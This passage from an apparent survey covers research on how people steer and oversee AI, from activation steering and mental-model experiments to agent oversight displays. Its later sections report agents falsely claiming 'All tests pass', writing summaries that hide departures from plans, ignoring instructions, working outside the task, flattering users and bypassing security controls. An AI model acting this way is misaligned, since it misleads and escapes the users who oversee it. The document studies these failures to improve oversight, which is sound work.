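$$r = r_{\text{dish}} + \omega_1 n_{\text{deliver}} + \omega_2 n_{\text{onion}} + \omega_3 n_{\text{plate}}$$

Each $n$ is 1 if the agent has just done that job itself and 0 otherwise. The weights $\omega$ change at random between training games, and the agent receives them as input, so it learns a different way of playing for each combination of weights. If $\omega_1$ is −1, for example, an agent that delivers a dish gains 1 for the dish and loses 1 for having delivered it. If its partner delivers the dish, the agent keeps the whole point, so it learns to leave deliveries to the partner. After training, a person can set each weight to "encourage" (1), "neutral" (0) or "discourage" (−1), and the agent changes its play without further learning.

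Adding these controls didn't make the agent a worse partner. In the first experiment, 59 people played with the agent while its weights were hidden and set to neutral. In four of five kitchens, they delivered more dishes with it than with an agent trained in the ordinary way, by playing with copies of itself. McDonald and Gonzalez attribute this to the random weights used in training, which acted like a varied set of partners.

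A second experiment let people use the controls. The 116 participants played with a partner whose settings they could choose, one whose settings were visible but fixed, and one whose settings were hidden. After adjusting for the score, participants rated the controllable partner 1.55 points more effective and 1.39 points more enjoyable than the hidden one on a 21-point scale. One extra delivered dish raised these ratings by about 1.25 points, slightly less than having the controls did. Visible but fixed settings made the partner seem more predictable than hidden ones did, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. Participants also minded more when a partner didn't follow its settings if they had chosen those settings themselves.

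Participants could choose their partner for a final round, and most were likely to pick the controllable one. Those participants often chose settings that didn't have the best average score. In three kitchens they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better. In a fourth, they split between two settings that both scored below the best. McDonald and Gonzalez read this as some evidence that people give up performance for a predictable partner, but they don't give a single figure for the loss. Participants may instead not have known which settings were best, because they had only three rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations of two controls with three positions each.

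The developers decide what users can control, since each behaviour needs its own reward before training starts. For example, a player can't set the AI chef to stay out of the way.

### Adding a direction to a model's activations

Activation steering adds a control to a language model after its training is over. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each stage, called activations. Changing these numbers changes what the model writes. One of the simplest ways to find a useful change, known as difference-in-means, works like this:

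1. Collect two sets of texts, such as 72 formal letters and 72 ordinary ones.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its activations at one stage.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract the ordinary average from the formal one. Whatever the two sets have in common largely cancels out. The remainder is the "direction" for formality.
4. While the model writes something new, add a multiple of this direction to its activations at the same stage.

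The last step is

$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength, which a slider can set. In an invented model with only three activations, the formal letters might average (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and the ordinary ones (0.1, 0.2, 0.1). The direction is then (0.8, 0, 0.4). With $\alpha = 0.5$, activations of (0.3, 0.7, 0.2) become (0.7, 0.7, 0.4). A negative $\alpha$ should make the text less formal.

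Nobody has to know why the model represents formality this way. But the direction includes every consistent difference between the two sets of texts. If the formal letters were also longer, the formality slider will probably affect length too.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe TalkTuner, an early prototype meant to give ordinary users such controls. They generated thousands of artificial conversations with users of different ages, genders, education levels and social status. They then trained simple classifiers to identify these attributes from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, a model now long out of date. A dashboard next to the chat displayed the classifiers' current guesses about the user. If the user corrected a guess, for example by fixing the gender at "male", the software shifted the activations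 in the matching direction and the chatbot answered again.

The 19 people who tried the dashboard were mostly students and researchers. After six turns of conversation, the system's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Participants preferred the dashboard to the plain chatbot and very much wanted the controls, although five were uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred about them.

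The controls also changed the content of the chatbot's answers, not only the tone. When the researchers set social status to low and asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot wrote that there were no direct flights, though it had suggested some before. A participant who asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got eight days after making the same change. These side effects were useful to people exploring the model's biases, but someone who only wanted cheaper suggestions might have believed the false answer about flights.

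### Steering compared with prompting

Adding a direction has to offer some advantage over simply asking for, say, a formal letter. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, using two small models from 2024. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it dealt with the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

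| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Retraining a small part of the model (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Direction trained to produce the concept (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Directions from sparse autoencoders | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting worked much better on the larger model, while the steering methods hardly changed or got slightly worse. Increasing the strength also made every steering method worse at handling the original request, so users can't make up for a weak effect by raising the strength further.

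The last row of the table covers directions that nobody chose in advance. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of components, which a language model then labels. Some of the poor scores came from bad labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched components to the tags that people had put on posts in online forums and kept only the best matches. Steering with these components performed nearly as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting.

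How much steering damages the text depends on what the steering is meant to change. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse when the model had to imitate public figures, which takes factual knowledge. Coherence scores fell to 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting.

These comparisons favor prompting in one respect, because every concept in *AxBench* came with a written description, which a language model turned into a good prompt. A user who feels that a draft is wrong but can't say why has no such description.

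### What a labelled slider controls

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes software that gives writers up to three sliders for each text. The software has a model, Qwen3.5-4B, write 30 versions of the text and finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most. A second language model compares versions from the two ends of each direction and names the direction, for example "Formality" or "Urgency".

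Sixteen people revised short texts with the sliders and also by prompting. Tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 minutes with prompting. People reported much less effort with the sliders and felt equally successful with both methods. All 16 said the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for them. One participant who wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable "couldn't think of how to describe it" but found a slider called "Dissonance".

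Nine participants felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompting, and they split eight to eight on which they would use for their own writing. Participants were told not to prompt while they had the sliders, and several wanted both. When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, they gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, which is not reliably above the neutral midpoint. Thirteen used a view that highlighted the changed words, so most had a way to spot unwanted changes. Nobody independently judged the finished texts, so we don't know whether the sliders made them any better.

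*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot's output with what people wanted. Fourteen people rated their preferences, such as budget or luxury, and then asked the chatbot for gift, restaurant, recipe and travel ideas. They used ordinary prompting and three kinds of steering: a slider from −100 to 100, a method that set the steering strength in advance by having them choose between pairs of answers, and a method that adjusted it according to their replies.

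| Interface | Correlation between setting and output | Correlation between user's preference and output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | none to set | 0.11 |
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Choosing between pairs first | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learning from replies | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The slider moved the output roughly as intended, and the answers matched people's preferences better than with prompting alone. But no steering interface made people feel significantly more in control than prompting did. The comparison also favored steering, because the chatbot was a small model and participants got no help with their prompts.

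In the third row of the table, the output matched people's preferences well but had almost nothing to do with the setting. Bo and colleagues found that some people had corrected a bad setting by typing. One participant ended up with a setting of 75% "budget" and then kept asking for designer gifts. The good match is therefore weak evidence that the control itself worked well.

Participants also wondered what the numbers on the slider meant, and whether they and the chatbot had the same idea of "luxury". Even experts can be unsure what a slider does. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers sliders for the components of an image model that made mistakes, some caused by words printed over a picture. When one participant turned down the components for text and turned up those for bananas, "zebra" fell from 72%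 to 11% and "banana" rose to 80%. All eight corrected every mistake, although only one understood that the slider multiplied a component's activation. Another corrected the mistake on one picture in four tries without working out what had caused it.

Participants did control the prediction in front of them, since they could see it change, but this didn't show that they had improved the model. Three of the eight worried that a change might disturb other components, and three pointed out that fixing one picture doesn't prove that the model will get the next one right. The mistakes were also chosen to be easy to see.

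None of these user studies included a dummy slider that moved the activations in a random direction. Some people would probably have felt that it worked, because a new version of a text is sometimes better by luck. Comparing the real sliders with dummy ones would show how much of the benefit comes from the labelled direction.

A control can also do the opposite of what the user asks. Some experimental film recommenders keep a written profile of each user, which the user can edit. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added sentences to such profiles saying that the user did or didn't want a certain kind of film, such as films in which the dog dies. They measured the chance that a film of that kind ranked above one of another kind. When a language model scored the films, asking for fewer such films lowered this chance by 2.7 percentage points. When the software ranked films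 by how similar their descriptions were to the profile, asking for more raised the chance by 6.4 points, but asking for fewer also raised it, by 4.7 points, presumably because the profile now mentioned that kind of film.

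## What a user needs to know

The cart experiment had no group that learned how the system worked. In the early 1980s, psychologists compared people taught only how to use a simple machine with people also taught how it worked, and researchers have since made the same comparison with learned systems. Whether the extra lesson helped seems to have depended on what people could do with what they learned.

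### Learning to operate a strange machine

Almost everyone can make a phone call without knowing how a phone works, though it seems obvious that knowing how a machine works should help someone operate it. To reconcile these observations, *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983; published as a journal article in 1984) proposed that such knowledge helps only if the user can work out from it what to do.

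Forty people learned to operate a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. Their aim was to make one of the lights flash. Half were first told that the panel fired the phasers, the energy weapons of the spaceship in *Star Trek*. A diagram showed them that power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, which stored it, and that the selector connected one accumulator to the phasers. The other half got no explanation. Everyone then practised the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

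| | Learned how it works first | Learned the steps by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses across three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |
| Short-cuts used a week later, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

The lesson took about 1,140 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so it didn't shorten training overall. It was more clearly useful when people could improve on the procedures they had been taught. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put useless steps into some of them. Someone who knows that all the power passes through the booster can tell, when the booster's light is off, that trying to fire is pointless, and can go straight to reporting the fault.

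The same reasoning sometimes misled people. In the group that knew how the panel worked, 28% of errors involved never pressing the firing button, compared with 5% in the other group. The people who made these errors in the first group had wrongly concluded that the phasers couldn't fire, and could have found out otherwise by pressing the button once.

In a second experiment, ten new people had to discover the procedures themselves. The five with the diagram averaged 7.4 actions to make the light flash for the first time, using a route that takes at least 7. Four of the five without it found a shorter, 5-action route, but only after an average of 26 actions. When malfunctions began, the group without the diagram averaged 23.1 actions per situation and the other group 9.2. By the final round, the averages were 8.2 and 8.4. Trial and error had led to equally efficient procedures, so the diagram's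 benefit was fewer trials. That benefit is small on a panel where a wrong button does nothing, but it would be larger for the translator with the inbox agent, because a failed trial could delete a contract.

The lesson had combined an entertaining story, some general principles and a map of the connections. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them in an experiment with 30 people. Some learned which control affected which component, with or without the *Star Trek* story. Others learned only the invented physics behind the phasers, including matter, antimatter and "energon rings", and the rest learned nothing about the device. People who knew what the controls were connected to averaged 6.3 actions per situation, compared with 21.0 for those who didn't. The story made no difference to people who knew the connections. Among those who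 didn't know them, the group with the physics lesson averaged 17.7 actions and the group with no lesson 24.3, but the effect of the story was not statistically significant.

So the useful part of this structural understanding was the part closest to functional understanding, because it told people what each control would do. Similarly, if the translator's agent reads only subject lines before it archives a newsletter, knowing this helps her because she can put a warning in the subject line. A lecture on neural networks would help her as little as the energon rings helped people use the panel. The panel also followed fixed rules, so people could infer from its diagram exactly what would happen next, but nobody can draw a diagram that lets a user do this for a large language model.

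### Teaching people how a recommender works

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tried a similar lesson with a system that adapts to its user. They built an internet radio station called AuPair and had 62 people use it for five days. A user started with an artist, and AuPair played music by similar artists. The user could then rate songs, ask for more or less of a quality such as energy, or tell the station to prefer or avoid songs with certain descriptions.

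Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on these controls. Half the participants had another 15 minutes on how AuPair chose songs. They learned, for example, that it calculated how similar artists were partly from the words people used about them, and gave more weight to a word that was common in texts about one artist but rare elsewhere. One practical consequence, of the kind Kieras and Bovair had in mind, is that asking for "Merseybeat" should steer the station more effectively than asking for "oldies".

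To measure understanding, the researchers asked six questions about which of four actions would best achieve a given goal. Each correct answer counted as 1 and each wrong one as −1, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so the total could range from −24 to 24. The group with the longer tutorial scored higher on both the first and fifth days.

Five days of use didn't significantly improve either group's score, but people who had learned only the controls became more confident that they understood the station, apparently from listening to it. They rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day and 5.25 on the fifth, almost the same as the better-taught group's 5.3.

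Neither the extra lesson (p = 0.129) nor a higher final score made people measurably happier with their playlists. But Kulesza and colleagues found that people whose scores rose most over the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting the station had been worth the effort. Improvement explained about 7% of the variation in those answers, and its link with satisfaction just missed significance (p = 0.053).

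These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since someone whose adjustments happen to work may learn from them. Kulesza and colleagues consider this less likely because improvement went with more adjustments only in the group with the longer tutorial. That is weak evidence, with about 30 people in each group. AuPair's small music library may also have hidden a benefit, because good steering couldn't produce a song it didn't have.

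The lesson had a clearer effect on people's confidence in using unfamiliar software, which rose in 22 of the 30 who had learned how AuPair worked and in 16 of the other 32. Those who had the lesson didn't find the station more mentally demanding than the others did. Teaching ordinary users something about how a system works is therefore feasible, and it seems to do little harm with a music station, where the user hears each bad choice and can skip it.

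### Knowing more and leaving more errors

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a language model whose mistakes users had to catch. Forty-eight people with little knowledge of AI writing tools had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. They could accept one, ignore them all, or type guidance into an instruction box. The researchers programmed the software to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

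Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained that a language model generates likely continuations of the text, that the software filters them, and that anything in the instruction box goes to the same model along with the letter. Rismani and colleagues expected the second group to steer more actively and leave fewer errors.

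| | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the software filters suggestions | 21% | 79% |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Instructions per 100 words | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained an error | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Accepted suggestions with errors, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| "Easy to use", out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 |

The better-informed group did know more, but it didn't steer differently on any of the five measures, which included how often people asked for suggestions, how much they edited them and how much of the letter they wrote themselves. Its finished letters contained more errors, according to the grammar checker Grammarly. The two groups' averages were two-thirds of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.67). If the error counts follow a bell curve, the average letter in this group had more errors than about three-quarters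 of the other group's letters. Ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone hardly differed.

Both groups screened the suggestions to some extent. If they had accepted suggestions at random, about 40% of those they accepted would have contained errors.

The evidence for several of these differences is weak. The difference in ease of use (d = 0.60) is no longer significant after correcting for tests of five kinds of opinion. The share of accepted suggestions that contained errors didn't differ significantly (p = 0.084), and although the number of such suggestions per word did (p = 0.015), that analysis was exploratory and uncorrected for multiple tests. Two-thirds of the group that learned only how to use the assistant were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. When the analysis included native language, the per-word difference was no longer significant (p = 0.073).

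In a pilot study with eight people, by contrast, 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who knew how the assistant worked contained errors, compared with 22% for the rest, a large effect of 0.83. Eight people are too few to prove much, but Rismani and colleagues used that effect to decide how many participants they needed, so the main study could easily have missed a modest difference in how people steered.

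The researchers tentatively interpret the results as overtrust. A detailed explanation may make a system seem competent, so that people rely on it too much, though they don't claim to have shown this. Participants who had seen the longer video did rate the suggestions as slightly more free of errors (2.13 out of 5 against 1.71), but this difference could be due to chance. These participants may also have concentrated on what a suggestion said and paid less attention to its spelling, or the longer video may have tired them. Five of the 24 did not correctly answer whether the assistant relied on AI, which everyone in the other group got right, and the researchers suspect that the video's length was partly to blame.

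The content of the explanation may matter more than its length. Participants couldn't use it to find the errors because it didn't cover which suggestions would be faulty. They were told that the software filtered the suggestions, and someone could reasonably take this to mean that the bad ones were already gone. Rismani and colleagues contrast their result with research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Drivers who understand its logic are better at overriding it when it becomes unsafe than drivers who know only the buttons. Drivers who understand the logic presumably know when to expect trouble, which participants couldn't learn from the video about the writing assistant.

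It is also hard to compare what people in these experiments understood. Kulesza and colleagues asked which action would achieve a goal, while Rismani and colleagues asked whether statements about the software were true. A person could do well on one test and badly on the other. In a proposal for a workshop on mental models in human-AI interaction, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) see this as a general problem. Researchers use interviews, drawings, prediction tests and several other methods, each with its own assumptions about what a mental model is. For steering, prediction tests seem the most relevant, because users act on what they expect the system to do.

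### Knowing where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied people's ability to predict when a system will be wrong. They called the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. In their experiments, people inspected simulated products for defects and could accept a program's recommendation or do the work themselves. People did better when the boundary was simple to describe and when the program failed consistently on the same kinds of case.

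Knowing where a system makes mistakes can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose the translator's agent sorts 100 messages into those that need an answer and those that don't, and gets 90 right. If all ten mistakes are among the 20 messages with attachments, and she knows this, she can catch every mistake by checking only those 20. If the mistakes are scattered at random, she has to check all 100 to be sure of catching them, even though the agent is just as accurate.

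She doesn't need to know why attachments cause trouble, only that they do. She could learn this about the system's behaviour by keeping a record of its mistakes, but she has to notice the mistakes first.

An update can make such knowledge useless. Suppose the company releases a new version of the agent that gets 95 messages right. It handles attachments perfectly but makes five mistakes on ordinary messages that the old version sorted correctly. The translator still checks only the 20 messages with attachments, finds nothing wrong, and misses all five mistakes. Although the agent is more accurate, it and the translator together now make five mistakes instead of none.

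In a second paper from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues showed that updates can have this effect on real users. They proposed measuring how well a new version preserves what the old one got right:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

In the example, the score is 85/90, or about 94%. A score of 100% means the update introduced no new mistakes. Developers can train for compatibility by penalising errors on cases the old version handled correctly, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat.

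The measure is harder to apply to a language model, which rarely has a fixed list of cases with one right answer each. But users of these models know the problem. Shome, Krishnan and Das, whose study of agents appears below, see it in users' reactions to the release of GPT-5. Someone who has learned how to phrase requests and what to double-check may have to learn some of it again, and they can't tell which of their habits have stopped working from a release note that reports only a higher score.

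### Guessing from a few answers

No user can test a general-purpose model on everything, so people form expectations from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks. In each example, a person learned whether one question had been answered correctly, then judged how likely a correct answer to another question was. People generalised consistently enough that software could predict from the two questions whether someone would change their mind about the second.

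A language model's abilities may not go together the way people expect. A human who can solve a hard physics problem can almost certainly add up a shopping bill, so people who see a model solve the problem will trust it to add up the bill too. If the model is unreliable at sums, they will have trusted it too much because it got the physics right.

As a result, a more capable model can be the riskier choice. Vafa and colleagues found that larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, particularly when the stakes are high. In such cases, a sensible user delegates only what they feel nearly certain the model will get right. A weak model fails so visibly that they delegate almost nothing, while a strong model's impressive answers make them feel certain about many things, including some that it gets wrong.

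Current models make far fewer elementary mistakes than GPT-4 did, so the particular failures in that study are out of date. The mechanism should persist as long as models still fail where a person with similar abilities wouldn't. Rarer failures might even be harder to anticipate, because users see fewer examples of them.

### What first-time users expect of agents

With an agent, users also have to guess what it can do, what it needs from them and whether it is still working. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use one for the first time. The participants used OpenAI's Operator and a rival, Manus, and each tried two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

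Most participants managed reasonably well and rated the agents as good or excellent to use, although the researchers had picked tasks they knew were doable. Participants often expected too much or too little of the agents. One thought she would have to supply the source material for her slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself. Others also expected too little, and split the job into steps and asked only for the first. The agent treated that step as the whole task and started completing it, which left them feeling trapped.

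Shome and colleagues call one consequence "prompt gambling". People hesitated to send a request because they couldn't tell how much work it would set off, and one was "kind of afraid to ask this a question" because the answer took so long. Several came to believe that the first prompt had to be perfect. It makes sense to put more effort into the first attempt when a correction takes several minutes, but users need a good mental model of the system to know what to include.

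Participants also misunderstood their own part in the work. Operator sometimes asked them to "take over" its browser so that they could sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought it was asking them to make the slides and said, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". Another wondered whether the agent would run faster if it stopped showing its progress.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical error, and many of those using Operator didn't realise it. Operator often froze without showing a message. People blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves, and kept rewording their prompts, which weren't the problem, until the interviewer stepped in. Knowing one fact, such as that some websites block automated visitors, would have helped them more than any better prompt.

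The two agents are more than a year old. Because no group received an explanation first, the study can show which expectations were wrong, but not how much better participants would have done with the right ones. Nearly all the knowledge they lacked was functional: whether the agent can make slides by itself, what the button does, and how to tell that the agent has stopped.

Mistaken beliefs of this kind can also do harm that the user never sees. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who assumes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in a project's ".gitignore". That list keeps certain files, such as those containing passwords, out of the project's shared history, but it doesn't necessarily hide them from an agent. The programmer may therefore send confidential data to another company even when the agent does what it was asked.

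### Knowing the job

Someone who knows exactly what an agent can do still needs domain knowledge to steer it. The largest body of evidence on this comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026.

A language model read the record of each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In a typical session, they sent about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each.

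If this division is typical, users mostly contribute judgements about the task, which depend on domain knowledge. An accountant who has never used Python can still tell the agent which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow, and notice when the script mishandles the end of the month. Anthropic would rate the accountant an expert at that task. A senior software engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

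The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. It also judged whether they had achieved their goal. "Verified success" also required evidence in the record, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation.

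| | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. But when something had gone wrong, experts reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 4% for novices.

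A background in programming mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Managers may be good at directing an agent, or they may be more likely to say "thanks, that works", which counts as verification. People outside software may also have attempted easier tasks, since these percentages lack the adjustments made to the expertise figures.

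The more serious weakness is that a model rated both expertise and success from the same records. Suppose two people know the same amount about a task, and one asks the agent to run tests. That request can raise their expertise rating, because the rating takes into account what users ask the agent to verify. If the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. The two ratings would rise together even if the tests changed nothing about the finished program. Similarly, a user whose session goes badly may receive more corrections from the agent and so look less expert, even though the failure came first.

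The looser measure of success still shows a gap of about 14 points, and it should be less affected by the first problem because it doesn't require hard evidence. But the same kind of model judged it from the same record. Anthropic checked some ratings against automatic logs and found that more than 90% of the sessions the model classified as writing or changing code had changed code. This supports the labels for the kind of work, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can recognise an expert.

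The expertise rating also mixes knowledge of the subject with knowledge of the tool. A user may give precise directions because they know accounting well, or because they have used Claude Code for months and know what it needs to be told. The second kind of knowledge is functional understanding. A cleaner study would test people on both kinds before they start, then have someone who hasn't seen the conversation judge the finished work. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe whether anyone went on to use the code.

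Experts and novices in one comparison differed in how much work the agent did per prompt, largely because they gave it different tasks. Each expert prompt set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. After Anthropic adjusted for differences such as the kind and value of the work, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the whole scale, this adds up to roughly 40% more actions and 60% more output, far less than the unadjusted differences.

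Even with these problems, the result fits the experiment in which people often trusted flawed plans, since people need to know what a task requires to recognise a flawed step. But domain knowledge isn't enough. The translator can tell that a contract is missing from her inbox when she looks for it, but she needs functional understanding to know whether the agent could have deleted it.

### What European law asks an overseer to understand

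What people must understand is now also a legal question. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loan applications. Rismani and colleagues describe the human oversight the Act calls for as the ability to notice, question and intervene when a system's output may be inappropriate or harmful.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following:

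- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Nothing in this list requires structural understanding. "Capacities and limitations" covers what the system can do and where it fails, which is closer to functional understanding and to the error boundary that Bansal and colleagues described. A long explanation of how a model works would not by itself satisfy the article, and if Rismani and colleagues are right about overtrust, it could make automation bias worse. Article 26 brings in domain knowledge by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign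 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under the Act as adopted, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

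## Seeing what the agent is doing

Overseers can only correct what they notice, and when an agent works through hundreds of messages in a few minutes, they mostly notice what the interface displays. Current agents show plans, running commentary, screenshots and summaries. Researchers tested in 2026 whether such displays help people find errors, and found that people often felt better informed than they were.

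### What an interface can show

Suppose the translator's agent has deleted a client's contract along with the old newsletters. Each kind of display gives her a different chance of finding out:

| Display | What it could reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent intends to delete messages, not archive them | Anything the agent does differently later |
| Current step | The agent is stuck, or in the wrong folder | Steps that pass too quickly to read |
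| Action log | A delete command on a client's message | Things the agent should have done but didn't |
| Changes made | The contract is gone | Effects outside the inbox, such as a cancelled subscription |
| Stated reasons | The agent took the contract for an advertisement | Causes that the written reasons leave out |
| Uncertainty | The agent was unsure about twelve messages | Mistakes it made with confidence |

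Ordinary software records the action log as the agent works and can compare the inbox before and after. But the language model whose work she is checking also writes the plan, the reasons and the final summary. If the model has misinterpreted something, its account may repeat the error.

Designers also have to decide how much to show. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) describes a designer who can't decide whether an agent should check in often, send one summary at the end, or do something in between. Showing everything also causes problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent's written plan next to its live actions, and eight of them said they switched between the two and often missed actions. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up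 on an agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or attention.

Highlighting can help people find the important part of an agent's work. VibeTrace, the system in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram and marks errors in red. With it, one user could see that the agent had finished its research but failed to turn it into a web page, and that permission to write files would solve the problem. But software can only mark the errors it recognises, such as a failed command. If an agent deletes the wrong message, the command still succeeds, so the software may not mark the mistake.

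### The agent's own summary

People who leave an agent to work often read only its final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the action logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical message contained four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

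That figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because a summary has to leave most things out. The method also matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if one of them, such as "updated all the files", described many actions.

Whether the agent's claims are true matters more. The researchers checked 99 claims against the logs by hand and found support for only 36. They checked only claims that simple matching rules could not resolve, so the supported share of all claims is probably higher. In one case the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them.

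Summaries also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. This suggests that a summary matching the plan is poor evidence that the agent followed it. The comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show that any particular statement in a summary was false.

### The failures users report

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drew up a first list of failures from 120 posts, then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds they had missed. The final list has 23 kinds of failure. A classifier found 6,623 accounts of them in 4,367 posts, and six kinds made up two-thirds of the accounts:

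| Failure | Share of accounts | Display most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running without progress | 15.4% | Current step |
| Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Changes made |
| Departs from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% | Plan next to the action log |
| Reports actions it never took | 10.3% | Action log |
| Uses far more resources than the job needs | 9.1% | Running cost |
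| Does work outside the task | 7.5% | Changes made |

The last column is an inference from what each display contains, and the study didn't test it. The shares are based on complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail. People tend to post about experiences that annoyed them, the largest communities were about coding or running models at home, and people can't report failures they didn't notice. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

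The study of 73 experienced users gives a different ranking. Each person read scenarios for five kinds of failure, so 14 to 17 people rated each kind. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, and 13 of 16 had seen excessive flattery or apology. Only five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen it expose private information. How often users had experienced a failure was practically uncorrelated with how often it appeared on Reddit.

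More severe failures tended to seem harder to notice, and the correlation was fairly strong (−0.61 across the 23 kinds). Failures that were both severe and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a serious action without asking, and reporting work that never happened. Users can see flattery in the reply itself, but they may see nothing on the screen when an agent bypasses a control.

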